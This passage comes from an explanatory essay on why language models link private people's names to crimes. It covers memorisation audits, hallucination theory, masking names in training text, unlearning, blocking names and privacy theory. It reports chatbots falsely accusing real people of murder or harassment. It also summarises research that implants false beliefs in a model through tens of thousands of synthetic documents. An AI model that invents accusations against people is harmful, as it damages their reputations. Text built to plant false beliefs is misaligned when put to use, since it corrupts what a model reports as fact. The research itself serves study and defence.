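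They also cite earlier work on an error closer to a false accusation. Asked for the capital of Canada, models sometimes answered Toronto, apparently because "Toronto" appears near "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. The wrong city was the more prominent one, as Marlby would be after her paper had hidden the defendants' names. But this error concerns a city and a country, and a model may handle a person and a crime differently, especially after a developer has trained it to be careful about accusations.

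### Auditing what models link to a name

Other researchers have measured how much models retain about individual people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built WikiMem, a dataset of more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about a person. To test whether a model links Jane Doe with biology, for example, the software completes a sentence about her profession with "biologist" and with 100 other answers, then checks which version the model assigns the highest probability.

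Some answers are probable for anyone, so the score subtracts the probability that the model gives the same answer for "this person". This correction is roughly analogous to PMI, but applied to a model instead of a corpus. A second correction uses misspelled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe", to remove guesses based on how the name looks.

Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the true answer came first in 38.8% of the wordings for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. If success with any one wording counts as memorisation, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Depending on the definition, someone deciding whether a model holds Tarrowby's data could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

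The less famous people in this study still had Wikidata entries, so they were far better documented than a roofer in a small town. Staufer tested five facts: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. WikiMem includes templates for "convicted of", but Staufer did not use them in this experiment. Staufer also did not count how often each name appeared near each fact, so the study shows that models retain more about people who are prominent online, but not specifically how co-occurrence affects what they retain.

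*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method for commercial models such as GPT-5, which outsiders can't use to score sentences of their choice. The researchers cut the last word of a sentence down to two letters and asked the model to complete it. They tested 50 kinds of fact on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 names that belonged to nobody. The models' answers converged on one value much more for the famous people, as one would expect if the models had learned something about them.

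Convergence did not guarantee a correct answer. Models often settled on "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person used, and on "+1" when asked for a phone number. When asked how many victims a person had, they returned "0" about 80% of the time, which fits poorly with the idea that models readily describe strangers as killers. But the test forced a one-word answer, whereas Holmen received a full biography. One small model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no confidence in any answer about the invented names, perhaps because its developers built in a safeguard.

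The researchers also let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o linked to their names. The model was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 kinds of fact, including eye colour at 74.3%. The researchers argue that it did more than guess the most common answer, because it was accurate even for rarer traits such as blue eyes. But they gave the model fragments that included the first two letters of the true answer alongside 20 random pairs of letters, which may have helped it. Correcting for what the model would answer about an unnamed person should remove some of this advantage.

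Names also carry clues. Answers were 50.3% accurate for participants who thought others could infer their national or cultural background from their name, against 28.4% for the rest. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same user studies. It explains that a correct answer can come from a memorised record, clues in the question, scattered details that the model combined, or what is typical of the population, so the answer alone doesn't show which of these produced it.

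One exception is a person's full date of birth. A model has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of guessing it, so a correct answer suggests that the date was in its training corpus. The details of a false accusation can also suggest what was in the corpus if they match a real case, as Bernklau said they did in the accusation against him. But such details could have come from a search.

### Why models invent facts about people

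A model can also say something false about a person without having seen the name near anything relevant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that a model fitted well to its training text will produce some errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. The two error rates are related as follows:

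rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgements − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

*V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which should be small after pretraining. When people's birthdays never appear in the corpus, no pattern links their names to dates, so the model can judge a proposed birthday no better than by tossing a coin and is wrong about half the time. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |*V*| / |*E*| is tiny. The lower bound on the rate of false statements is then close to 100%.

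A related result covers facts that appear only once in the corpus. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of what a corpus contains about private people probably appears only once. A single report in a weekly paper might be the only text that connects Tarrowby with a church roof, a trade or an age.

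Later training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will tend to get one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main tests are scored.

The theory explains why a model might invent a life story for Holmen, but not why that story was about murder rather than, say, a career as an electrician.

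Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default. Internal features that respond to familiar names, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress this default. The model declined to answer about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, but when the researchers switched on the features for known names, it answered that he played chess. The model may also guess without such intervention when a name is familiar but it has few facts about the person.

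Marlby would be at risk of this kind of error. A model might recognise her name from her 500 bylines, but the stories contain almost nothing about her life, so it could describe her using the material around her name. Holmen should have been safer, because the default should stay in place for a name that hardly appears in a corpus. Either his name appeared more often in the training data than noyb's archive search suggests, or something else in ChatGPT overrode the default. The Anthropic experiment doesn't show which, because it covered one model and did not involve accusations.

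Common facts can also push out rare ones. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies pairs of facts that share some of their wording, and finds that a model tends to give the answer belonging to the more frequent fact. The error rate *R* rises with the logarithm of the relative popularity *P* of the two facts:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P* / *P*c)

Here α sets how steeply errors rise, and *P*c is the ratio at which the formula gives no errors. Each tenfold increase in the common fact's relative popularity raises errors by the same amount, whether the ratio goes from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Larger models also make more of these errors. Shao and colleagues found that larger models recalled more true links, so a larger model may be better at remembering a person but also more likely to replace an obscure fact with a familiar one.

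This fits namesake errors well. If a notorious offender shares a name with a piano teacher, the question "Who is he?" is worded the same for both, and far more text links the name to the crime. It might also explain role confusion, since court reports usually give the age and home town of the accused but seldom those of the journalist.

An older experiment shows how strongly probable wording can influence a model's answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher, a task with one correct answer. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. In one failure, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Current models are far more capable, so those percentages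 are out of date. But like the story about Holmen, the wrong answer was fluent and had little to do with the correct one.

### Do models learn "acquitted", "alleged" and "false"?

Tarrowby's PMI with theft would be the same whether the magistrates acquitted or convicted him. Words such as "alleged", or the labels that Japanese newspapers attach to a surname, don't change it either. These words protect someone only if the trained model still connects them with the accusation.

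Current models have little trouble with such words when they can read the report. It is harder to tell what they retain after training on it, when they no longer have the text. The low negation ratios that Zhang and colleagues measured give some reason for concern, because those models had learned which words went together but hardly distinguished a statement from its opposite. But none of their training texts denied anything, and the word "not" appeared only in the test.

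Models can absorb a false claim when enough documents assert it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated one false claim as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. One claim, about a real person, was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, when he had in fact joined.

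The trained models usually repeated claims of this kind and used them in other tasks. They mostly held to them even when a prompt warned that they had just learned something false, or when a second model argued against them for several turns. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less stable. An invented conviction of an unknown person would probably be easy to implant because it contradicts nothing else in the corpus, but the researchers describe no such example.

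They also examined whether a model resists if it has reason to recognise the documents as false, and concluded that this undermines the training only in extreme cases. Calling a claim "false" in a news story may therefore not be enough to stop a model from learning it. Still, tens of thousands of documents written to support a claim are very different from a few reports that a court has rejected one. The documents also state the claim outright, whereas a byline only places a name near it.

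*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) covers EU laws, internet standards and retracted scientific papers. When the EU corrects a published law, it leaves the original unchanged and issues a separate notice with the corrected wording. In a corpus, the notice can become separated from the error, as a newspaper's correction can from its article.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model from the Olmo 3 family confidently answered a scientific question without taking account of a later retraction or revision. One example can't show how often this happens. It also can't show whether the model never saw the correction or saw it and failed to learn it.

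*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) controls the training text more closely. The researchers add false statements to a model's training data, then test the model's factual answers and the decisions that depend on them. One part uses social media posts about bushfires together with corrections the researchers wrote. Researchers could use the same design to study acquittals, with an accusation in one document and the verdict in another. However, for good ethical reasons, none of the false claims they invented refers to a real person. Nor does any of these studies measure what happens to "acquitted" or "alleged" in a crime report.

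### The missing experiment

The evidence is stronger for some steps of the usual explanation than for others. Models recall true links better when the two items have appeared together often and close to each other. They can learn that two items occur together without learning how they are related, and the Toronto mistake suggests that this can lead to a false answer. They also make confident errors about people they have little information on. But the studies of co-occurrence deal with email addresses, towns and animals, and the audits of people deal mostly with neutral facts such as birthplace. None of these studies or audits shows that putting a person's name near mentions of crimes makes a model call that person a criminal.

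A developer's own safety test comes closest to measuring the harm. In the report on the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers asked candidate models about private people, sometimes with prompts that assumed a lawsuit that had never happened. The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little training text. Most also refused to write about the people or added disclaimers, though results varied considerably between names and languages. This suggests that training a model to be careful can prevent many such accusations. But the developers did not compare people by how often their names appeared near mentions of crimes, so the test doesn't show whether court reporters are at greater risk than other people.

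Researchers could write synthetic local news about invented people, mix it with ordinary text, and train otherwise identical models on different versions. They would assign names to roles at random so that the names themselves could not explain the result.

| Group of invented people | What the stories contain | What a high rate of false accusations would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters, defendants named | Byline on 500 crime stories | Nearness to crime is risky, if sports reporters have a lower rate |
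| Court reporters, defendants given initials | The same 500 stories with initials | Hiding defendants adds risk, if the group above has a lower rate |
| Sports reporters | Byline on 500 match reports | Any frequent byline is risky |
| Acquitted defendants | Three stories each, ending in acquittal | The model kept the charge and lost the verdict |
| People in no story | Nothing | The model invents crimes without any nearby text |

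The researchers would ask about each person by name and also ask who committed each crime, since hiding the defendants may change only the answers to the second question. They could repeat the experiment with 3, 30 and 500 bylines to see whether risk rises with the logarithm of the count, as recall did for Shao and colleagues. They should test each model before and after it is trained to decline to answer, because that training might hide an association without removing it.

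Detecting differences in rare errors would require many names. If a model falsely accused 2% of court reporters and 0.5% of sports reporters, researchers would need about 860 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 500 stories per person, that is 430,000 stories per group. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents to implant a single claim, so this project would be larger but not unrealistic.

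Another set of models would receive one of the stories through retrieval with each question but would never train on them. If these models confused the reporter with the defendant and the trained models did not, an error like the one about Bernklau would most likely come from the live search.

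## What happens when names are removed from training text

If software finds every mention of a name in a crime report and replaces it, a model can't learn from that report to link the person with the crime. Researchers have measured how often software misses names and how much masking reduces a model's abilities. They know less about how replacing names affects other people, such as those whose real names the software happens to use as replacements.

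### From a name to a replacement

Suppose a developer wants to mask the names in this sentence about the church roof: "Joan Pellow reported Edmund Tarrowby, and Tarrowby confessed." The software must first find them. Many tools combine fixed patterns, which work well for phone numbers, with a named-entity recogniser, a model that labels words as names of people, places or organisations.

The software then has to link "Edmund Tarrowby" and "Tarrowby" as the same person. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) reports that Presidio, a popular open-source tool, doesn't do this. It can therefore treat one person inconsistently within a document. The developer must also decide whom to protect and what to put in place of each name. GPT-NL's team makes the first decision partly with lists of public figures.

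| Method | Masked sentence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "reported, and confessed." | Breaks the grammar |
| One label for everyone | "NAME reported NAME, and NAME confessed." | Hides who confessed |
| Numbered labels | "PERSON 1 reported PERSON 2, and PERSON 2 confessed." | Reads unnaturally |
| Initials | "Joan P. reported Edmund T., and T. confessed." | People who know the case can recognise him |
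| Invented names | "Ruth Colley reported Martin Hale, and Hale confessed." | A real Martin Hale may exist |

Numbered labels and consistent invented names both show that the person who confessed is not the person who reported the theft, but a single label for everyone loses that distinction. A model trained on millions of sentences labeled that way might become worse at telling witnesses from culprits, though no study seems to have tested this.

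### Whose name does the thief get?

The risk of linking a crime to a real person who shares an invented name, such as one of the many men called Jan de Vries, depends on how the software chooses names. If it draws at random from a long list, each name will be linked to only a few crimes. A language model that picks the most likely name may use the same one for many crimes.

In *Fill-in-the-Blanks*, Szawerna and Suchardt used two small language models to fill the gaps left by removing personal details from English and Swedish news articles. One of them, RoBERTa, inserted "Trump" 30 times among 1,428 replacements, especially in passages about Twitter or a presidency. The researchers also warn that documents written from a template will get identical replacements. Court reports repeat many phrases, such as "the magistrates fined". If the surrounding words are the same each time, software like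 this could give thousands of defendants the same name.

RoBERTa also sometimes gave two people in an article the same name. If one was a witness and the other a defendant, the masked text would present them as the same person, confusing their roles before training began. Only about 30% of RoBERTa's replacements were acceptable, and the other model, Qwen, did worse. Larger models might do better, but the researchers tested none with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

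Another method that Szawerna and Suchardt describe replaces names with others that the software found elsewhere in the data. In a newspaper archive, this could attribute Tarrowby's theft to a real woman who had appeared only for winning a flower show.

Szawerna and Suchardt judged whether the replacements suited the text. No published study seems to have measured whether a model trained on such text would generate accusations against people with the replacement names. A developer could test this by training one model on crime reports with numbered labels and another on the same reports with invented names, then asking both models about the invented names. Until someone runs this test, numbered labels are safer for crime reports.

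### What masking costs the model

In *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023), Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub masked the names of people, places and organisations in about 287,000 news articles and 25,000 film reviews. They fine-tuned one small model to summarise the articles and another to classify the reviews as positive or negative. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. They also measured how many names each method for inserting invented names missed in a standard set of labelled text.

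| Training text | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Film reviews (F1) | People's names missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.82 | 88.42 | Not applicable |
| Labels, using the recogniser spaCy | 41.59 | 87.65 | Not reported |
| Invented names, using spaCy | 41.93 | 88.06 | 23.00% |
| Labels, using the recogniser FLAIR | 39.05 | 87.88 | Not reported |
| Invented names, using FLAIR | 40.25 | 88.14 | 2.48% |
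| Invented names, using GPT-3 and ChatGPT | 38.62 | 88.15 | 34.36% |

Masking hardly affected the film reviews, because a reader can usually tell whether someone liked a film without knowing any names. It hurt the summaries more, because a summary has to state correctly who did what. Replacing names with invented ones worked slightly better than replacing them with labels, with either recogniser. Even in the best masked version, the ROUGE-L score, which takes word order into account, fell from 36.33 to 29.36.

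spaCy seems to preserve the summaries better than FLAIR, but partly because it leaves more of the original text alone, including almost a quarter of people's names. FLAIR's low miss rate may also be too flattering, since its developers had trained it on the same collection that supplied the test. A developer who chose a masking tool only by how well the resulting model performed could end up with the one that protected the fewest people.

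Some earlier developers avoided the problem by leaving names in the text. For *KLUE*, Park, Han and colleagues (2021) trained Korean language models on 63 gigabytes of text, including 12.8 million news articles. They replaced 16 kinds of personal detail that follow standard formats, such as phone, passport and bank account numbers, but not personal names. The replacements changed 1.2% of the corpus and had little effect on the models' performance, so they concluded that privacy and language ability are compatible. That may be true for details like bank account numbers, but the experiment didn't test it for names.

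### Training a model not to predict names

A developer can also leave names in the text but never train the model to produce them. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, did this with BERT-type models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Normally the training software hides 15% of the words at random. Boutet and colleagues stopped it from hiding names, other direct identifiers, or any word that appeared in only one person's records.

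The researchers fine-tuned models on 928 hospital discharge summaries. About 60% of the distinct words appeared in only one patient's records, but these made up less than 3% of the running text, so the models still had plenty to learn from without them. They then counted how many identifiers each model predicted at least once. A privacy score of 1 means the model predicted none of the identifiers, and 0 means it predicted all of them.

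With ordinary training, the largest model's score fell to 0.92. Masking direct identifiers by replacing them with "X" before training raised the score only to about 0.94 and made the model worse at predicting words. With the new method, the score stayed around 0.99. The researchers also tested whether an auditor who already had the records could tell which patients' data the model had trained on. When the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of patients outside the training data, the test correctly identified 31% of those in it after ordinary training, 27% after masking and 2% with the new method. Masking helped little because each patient's records still contained rare words that pointed to that patient.

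This method would protect Tarrowby less well than it protects a patient. The model never has to predict his name, but the name is still in the input when the model has to predict "theft", so it could learn that the name makes "theft" more likely. Boutet and colleagues measured whether their models produced identifiers, not what the models would predict about a person named in the question. The method may help when someone asks who stole the lead, but not when someone asks who Edmund Tarrowby is, which is the kind of question that led Bernklau and Holmen to the accusations against them.

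### Removing one person's details can expose another's

If Tarrowby gets his name removed from the corpus and the developer retrains the model, the new model may reveal someone else's details that the old one did not. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect with email addresses. The researchers inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia articles, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on those articles. They then prompted the model with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

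When the researchers removed every address that the model had revealed and retrained it, other addresses appeared. It took four rounds of removal and retraining before the same snippets produced no more. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Models retrained without removals revealed fewer new addresses, so the randomness of training doesn't explain the effect. The newly exposed addresses seem to have been close to the threshold of memorisation from the start.

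Adding addresses had a larger effect. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, while one trained on all of them revealed 283. The extra addresses also made the original ones up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

Shared names explain part of this, because text about one John can help a model recall another John's address. In another experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on later text that did not contain them. When the researchers removed the later passages containing names that matched those addresses and repeated the training, only 10 of the addresses became extractable.

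These results favour masking everyone at once over removing people one by one as they complain. They also suggest that invented names might cause a problem. If the software often uses "Edmund" as a replacement name, the model might more easily recall a real Edmund whom the software missed. Borkar and colleagues did not test this. An email address is also easier to recognise in a model's output than a link between a name and a crime.

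### When 99% is not enough

Suppose software finds 99% of the mentions of people's names, about the rate at which the German court software finds direct identifiers. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of a person's *n* mentions remains in the text is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For someone mentioned 100 times, that is about 63%.

| Mentions in the corpus | Chance that one survives at 95% recall | At 99% recall | At 99.9% recall |
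|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 625, like Hester Marlby's bylines | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 46% |

To get the risk of missing at least one mention below 5% for someone mentioned 100 times, the software would need a recall of about 99.95%. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a set of annotated human rights judgments for testing such software, counts a person as masked only if the software has masked every mention.

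In practice, misses are not independent. The German software missed the witness called Wiese every time. *RAT-Bench* (2026), another test of anonymisation tools, found that recall dropped sharply when names appeared in an unusual form, such as spelled out. Tools that use language models did better. Someone whose name regularly appears in an unusual form can therefore be missed many times, while other people are almost fully protected.

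In the extreme case, software might always miss 1% of names and always find the rest. Someone mentioned 100 times would then have a 1% chance of exposure instead of 63%, but if the software missed their name, all 100 mentions would survive. An average of one mention per person survives in both cases, so the same recall can mean slight exposure for most people or complete exposure for a few.

A model may not learn a fact from a single surviving mention, since models recall a link between two items better when the two have often appeared together. The size of the corpus also matters. *Hubble* (2025) tested memorisation by planting passages, including private details, in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the larger set, where the passages made up a smaller share of the text, were less likely to memorise them.

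But Borkar's models reproduced some addresses that appeared only once in their training text. Those models were fine-tuned on a small dataset, many of them for three passes, so a single mention had more influence than it would among trillions of tokens. One surviving mention of Tarrowby's name would probably have little effect on a large model, while 100 surviving mentions of a name like Wiese could create a lasting link.

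### How well can attacks undo masking?

Researchers often test masking by asking a model to restore the missing names. Ochs and Habernal argue that these tests largely overestimate how well models can restore names, because the model often has access to the answers. In the Swiss test, for example, the researchers had given GPT-4 news articles that named the people, so masking the rulings could not have kept those names secret. Charpentier and Lison's models had probably been pretrained on the original human rights judgments.

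Ochs and Habernal also discuss an experiment by Lukas and colleagues, in which models trained on human rights judgments restored up to 18% of the people's names in masked versions of the text. Models trained only on the masked versions restored none. This is encouraging for developers who mask a corpus before training, although the models were versions of GPT-2 and the test covered only names that the masking software had found.

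For their own test, Ochs and Habernal chose text that a model was unlikely to have seen. They masked details in 28 Czech court notices, whose web links the courts normally delete within 30 days, and in transcripts of 41 little-watched travel videos that were newer than the model they tested. They then gave that model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, three guesses for each detail. It restored 5.5% of the masked details in the notices and 19.1% in the transcripts.

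The model did much worse with people. It restored only 0.8% of the personal names in the notices, about two out of 243. It could do this because one sentence containing an official's name appeared three times in a notice, and Presidio masked the name in only two of them, so the model copied it from the third. A single missed name can therefore expose every other mention of it in the same document, even if one mention is too little for a model to memorise in training.

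Ochs and Habernal conclude that a proper test requires private text that no model has seen. Their university's ethics board refused their request to use leaked documents. Their criticism is fair if the question is how well the masking software works. But a real attacker can also read newspapers, so it makes little difference to Tarrowby whether he was identified because the software failed or because of what the local paper printed.

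### Removing a name after training

If masking fails, machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative to retraining. It adjusts a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods against four requirements:

- The model no longer gives the deleted information.
- It still answers well about everything else it learned.
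- An outsider can't tell from its answers that someone asked for a deletion.
- The developer can produce evidence that the deletion worked.

No method met all four in their main comparison, which used a standard test called TOFU. Only one preserved enough of the model's other knowledge, and outsiders could still tell from the model's answers that something had been deleted. An odd gap in a chatbot's knowledge could suggest that someone like Tarrowby has something to hide.

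Tiwary and colleagues then added a filter. The original model drafts an answer, and software compares how likely that answer is under the original and unlearned models. If the draft seems to contain deleted information, the software rejects it and the original model drafts another. This improved the average scores on all four requirements, although the models still had less knowledge of other subjects than a retrained model would. But the original model is still in use, and its parameters still contain whatever it memorised about Tarrowby, so keeping that information out of the final answer depends on the filter as well as on unlearning.

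Unlearning also requires the developer to specify what the model should forget, which is hard in a case like Holmen's, where there may be no stored claim.

### Blocking a name in answers

A provider can also stop its chatbot from writing a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and the chatbot could soon write it again. Other names stayed blocked at the time, including those of Brian Hood, the Australian whistleblower, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment.

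A block takes effect at once, but a filter that looks only for a name can't distinguish one David Mayer from another, so it blocks answers about all of them. It may also miss a nickname, a misspelling or a description such as "the mayor who exposed the bribery scandal". Blocking a common name such as "Jan de Vries" would affect many more people than blocking a rare one such as "Edmund Tarrowby". Like imperfect unlearning, an abrupt refusal also shows the user that the provider doesn't want the chatbot to discuss something about the person.

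### How a search brings the name back

Even if the developer masked every mention of Tarrowby in the training text, a live search could still find his name in the newspaper's unmasked copy of the story. The model could repeat the name from the page without having seen it before. Yermilov's models could still summarise news after training on articles full of invented names.

A provider could run the same masking software on every page the search finds. But if the software replaced "Tarrowby" with "PERSON 2", the model couldn't tell whether the page was about the man in the question. That may be a good result for a private person with an old conviction. If the user had asked about the mayor's conviction for fraud, masking would hide information that voters need. The software would therefore again have to determine who counts as a public figure, this time while the user waits.

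## Should training corpora follow newsroom naming rules?

Even if masking worked perfectly, a developer would need a reason to use it on Tarrowby's name. The report was true, the paper printed it lawfully, and anyone could read it. Newsrooms that withhold or remove such names do have a reason, and the argument for applying it to training corpora runs as follows:

1. A true report of a minor or old offence can go on harming the person it names, especially when strangers can find it by searching for the name.
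2. Newsrooms are right to withhold or remove a name when that harm outweighs the public's need for it.
3. A model trained on the report may reveal the offence to anyone who asks, long after a newsroom would have removed the name.
4. Someone who makes personal information easier to find shares responsibility for the harm, even if the information was already public.
5. Developers can protect names at a cost that is worth paying.

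So developers should protect names in training corpora much as newsrooms protect them in print.

A critic can doubt any of these premises. Two-thirds of the Americans Deborah Dwyer surveyed put the public's right to know above reducing harm. A large model may retain nothing from a single report, so the claim about models is stronger for people mentioned on many pages. The argument also covers only true information. Preventing false accusations would be another reason for masking, but no experiment has yet shown how far masking prevents them.

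The most disputed premises are that anyone who reuses public information takes on new responsibility, and that the benefits of protection outweigh its drawbacks. Two ideas from privacy law and theory support the first premise.

### Practical obscurity

By the late 1980s, the FBI had rap sheets, or summaries of arrests and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Reporters Committee, which later sued, recounts that the FBI released his brothers' records after they died. The FBI refused to release his because he was still alive.

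In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists argued that an FBI criminal record was already public because courts document arrests and convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FBI, citing a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information" (quoted in Davis, 2001, *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*). Practical obscurity is the protection people get when public information about them is hard to find.

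Before the web, Tarrowby would have had plenty of this protection. A landlord would have needed to know which town he came from and roughly when he was in court, then leaf through old newspapers. An online archive removes most of that protection, and a chatbot with search removes more, because the landlord doesn't have to open the article. The court also noted that rap sheets sometimes contained information about people with similar names, so combining records caused such mix-ups long before chatbots did.

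The ruling interprets the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what the American government must release and doesn't bind private companies. Davis quotes Harry Hammitt, an expert on the act, who pointed out soon after the decision that a news organisation could send reporters to courthouses, copy the same records and build its own searchable database without legally invading anyone's privacy. A developer who crawls newspapers is more like that news organisation than the FBI. The decision therefore supports a moral argument for protecting Tarrowby but gives him no legal claim against an American developer.

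Davis also objects that the court treated information as being about either the government or an individual, when it is often about both. Medico's record might have helped the public judge a defence contract. Keeping such records obscure can protect a roofer, but it can also protect a contractor whom voters have good reason to ask about.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to tell these cases apart. It holds that information about people should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, such as medicine or education. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to let an employer know. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to explain how surveillance in public can violate privacy. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, though critical of the theory, describes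 it as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information with five parameters. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality. Tarrowby's case shows that these parameters can change a great deal while the facts stay the same.

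| Parameter | The local paper's report | A chatbot's answer years later |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A defendant in a current case | An applicant for a flat |
| Sender | A newspaper whose editor knows the case | A company that knows nothing about it |
| Recipient | Readers of the town's news | A landlord, perhaps in another country |
| Type of information | A court report | Part of someone's personal history |
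| Transmission principle | Published once, as news | Given on request to anyone who types his name |

A new flow of information can still be acceptable. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the established norm, then compares the old and new practices by whose interests they affect, how they affect values such as fairness and freedom, and whether they serve the purposes of the setting. Court reporting exists partly so that the public can see how courts treat people. A chatbot can explain how magistrates sentence lead thieves without naming Tarrowby, but it can hardly explain a mayor's fraud trial to voters without naming the mayor. The theory leads to much the same distinction as the German press code.

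Nissenbaum concedes that her presumption is open to criticism, since some practices may have become established only because powerful people favoured them. The theory also applies more easily to answers than to training, because the roofer is harmed when the landlord gets an answer about him, and nobody reads through billions of pages of training data to find out about him. However, Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a sixth parameter, for what the recipient does with the information. That would cover a developer who copies court reports to train a model, even before anyone asks the model a question.

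### Text meant for the public

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies contextual integrity to language models. It distinguishes text that anyone can read from text that its author meant for everyone. For example, a programmer may post a phone number on a code-sharing site so that users can report bugs, and a model trained on that page may give the number to people with no interest in the code. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text explicitly intended for public use.

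A newspaper report would seem to pass easily when it is first published. Brown and colleagues add that the text should be meant for the public "both at present and into the future", and they warn that a model trained on an old version of a page can become an unintended archive of what the page used to contain. Once Tarrowby's newspaper removes his name, it no longer intends the public to read the version that names him. The principle therefore gives developers a stronger reason to follow a newspaper's later removals than to mask a name that the newspaper still prints.

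They are sceptical of masking in general. In one of their examples, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. If Alice's messages are deleted, Bob's still contain the news, in words that software may not recognise as private. A crime report is easier to protect, since removing the name hides Tarrowby from most strangers, but a forum post about "the roofer who robbed St Mary's" could still identify him to people in the town.

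### The public record and the powerful

Tofel argues in *Journalism Vindicates the Need to Remember, Not a Right to Forget* that newspapers should own up to what they published instead of removing it. Nobody can know which obscure young people will matter later. In 1951 Ted Kennedy, then a 19-year-old student near Boston, paid someone to take an exam for him. The public learned about it only in 1962, when he was running for the Senate. If a newspaper had reported the cheating at the time and later removed his name, voters might have lost a relevant fact.

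This is a strong objection to unpublishing but a weaker one to masking names in a training corpus, because masking leaves the newspaper's archive unchanged, and historians and reporters can still find the name there. A developer can also restore Kennedy's name in the next corpus once he runs for office, provided the original text survives. Still, people who rely on chatbots may never open the archive, so they could miss the information.

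Tofel would rather have newspapers add updates, and the Los Angeles Times column *Some newspapers are deleting old crime stories to give people fresh starts* also recommends this. If a court acquits a suspect, the editor can add a note to the arrest story. In a corpus, the note would stay with the story, unlike a separate correction, though a model might still not learn from the note.

Naming rules can also shield people who deserve scrutiny. A rich businessman can hire lawyers to request removals, while someone with an old arrest for marijuana possession may not know that he can ask. Automatic masking partly solves this because it covers both people without a request, but it needs exceptions for powerful people, including some who hold no office. The Supreme Court treated Medico as a private citizen, so a rule that masked private citizens would have hidden his name in stories about the congressman.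 Developers could follow the newspapers in Cleveland and Bangor, which don't remove names from stories about corruption. That exception would still leave names masked when powerful people committed other kinds of misconduct.

### Rules without an editor

Newsroom rules depend on an editor who knows the story, and a corpus has no such editor. But a rule for a whole category of cases can also respect both the public's interest and the person's. In Medico's case, the Supreme Court approved what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) calls "categorical balancing". A private citizen's privacy nearly always outweighs the public's interest in seeing their rap sheet, so officials may withhold all such rap sheets without considering individual circumstances.

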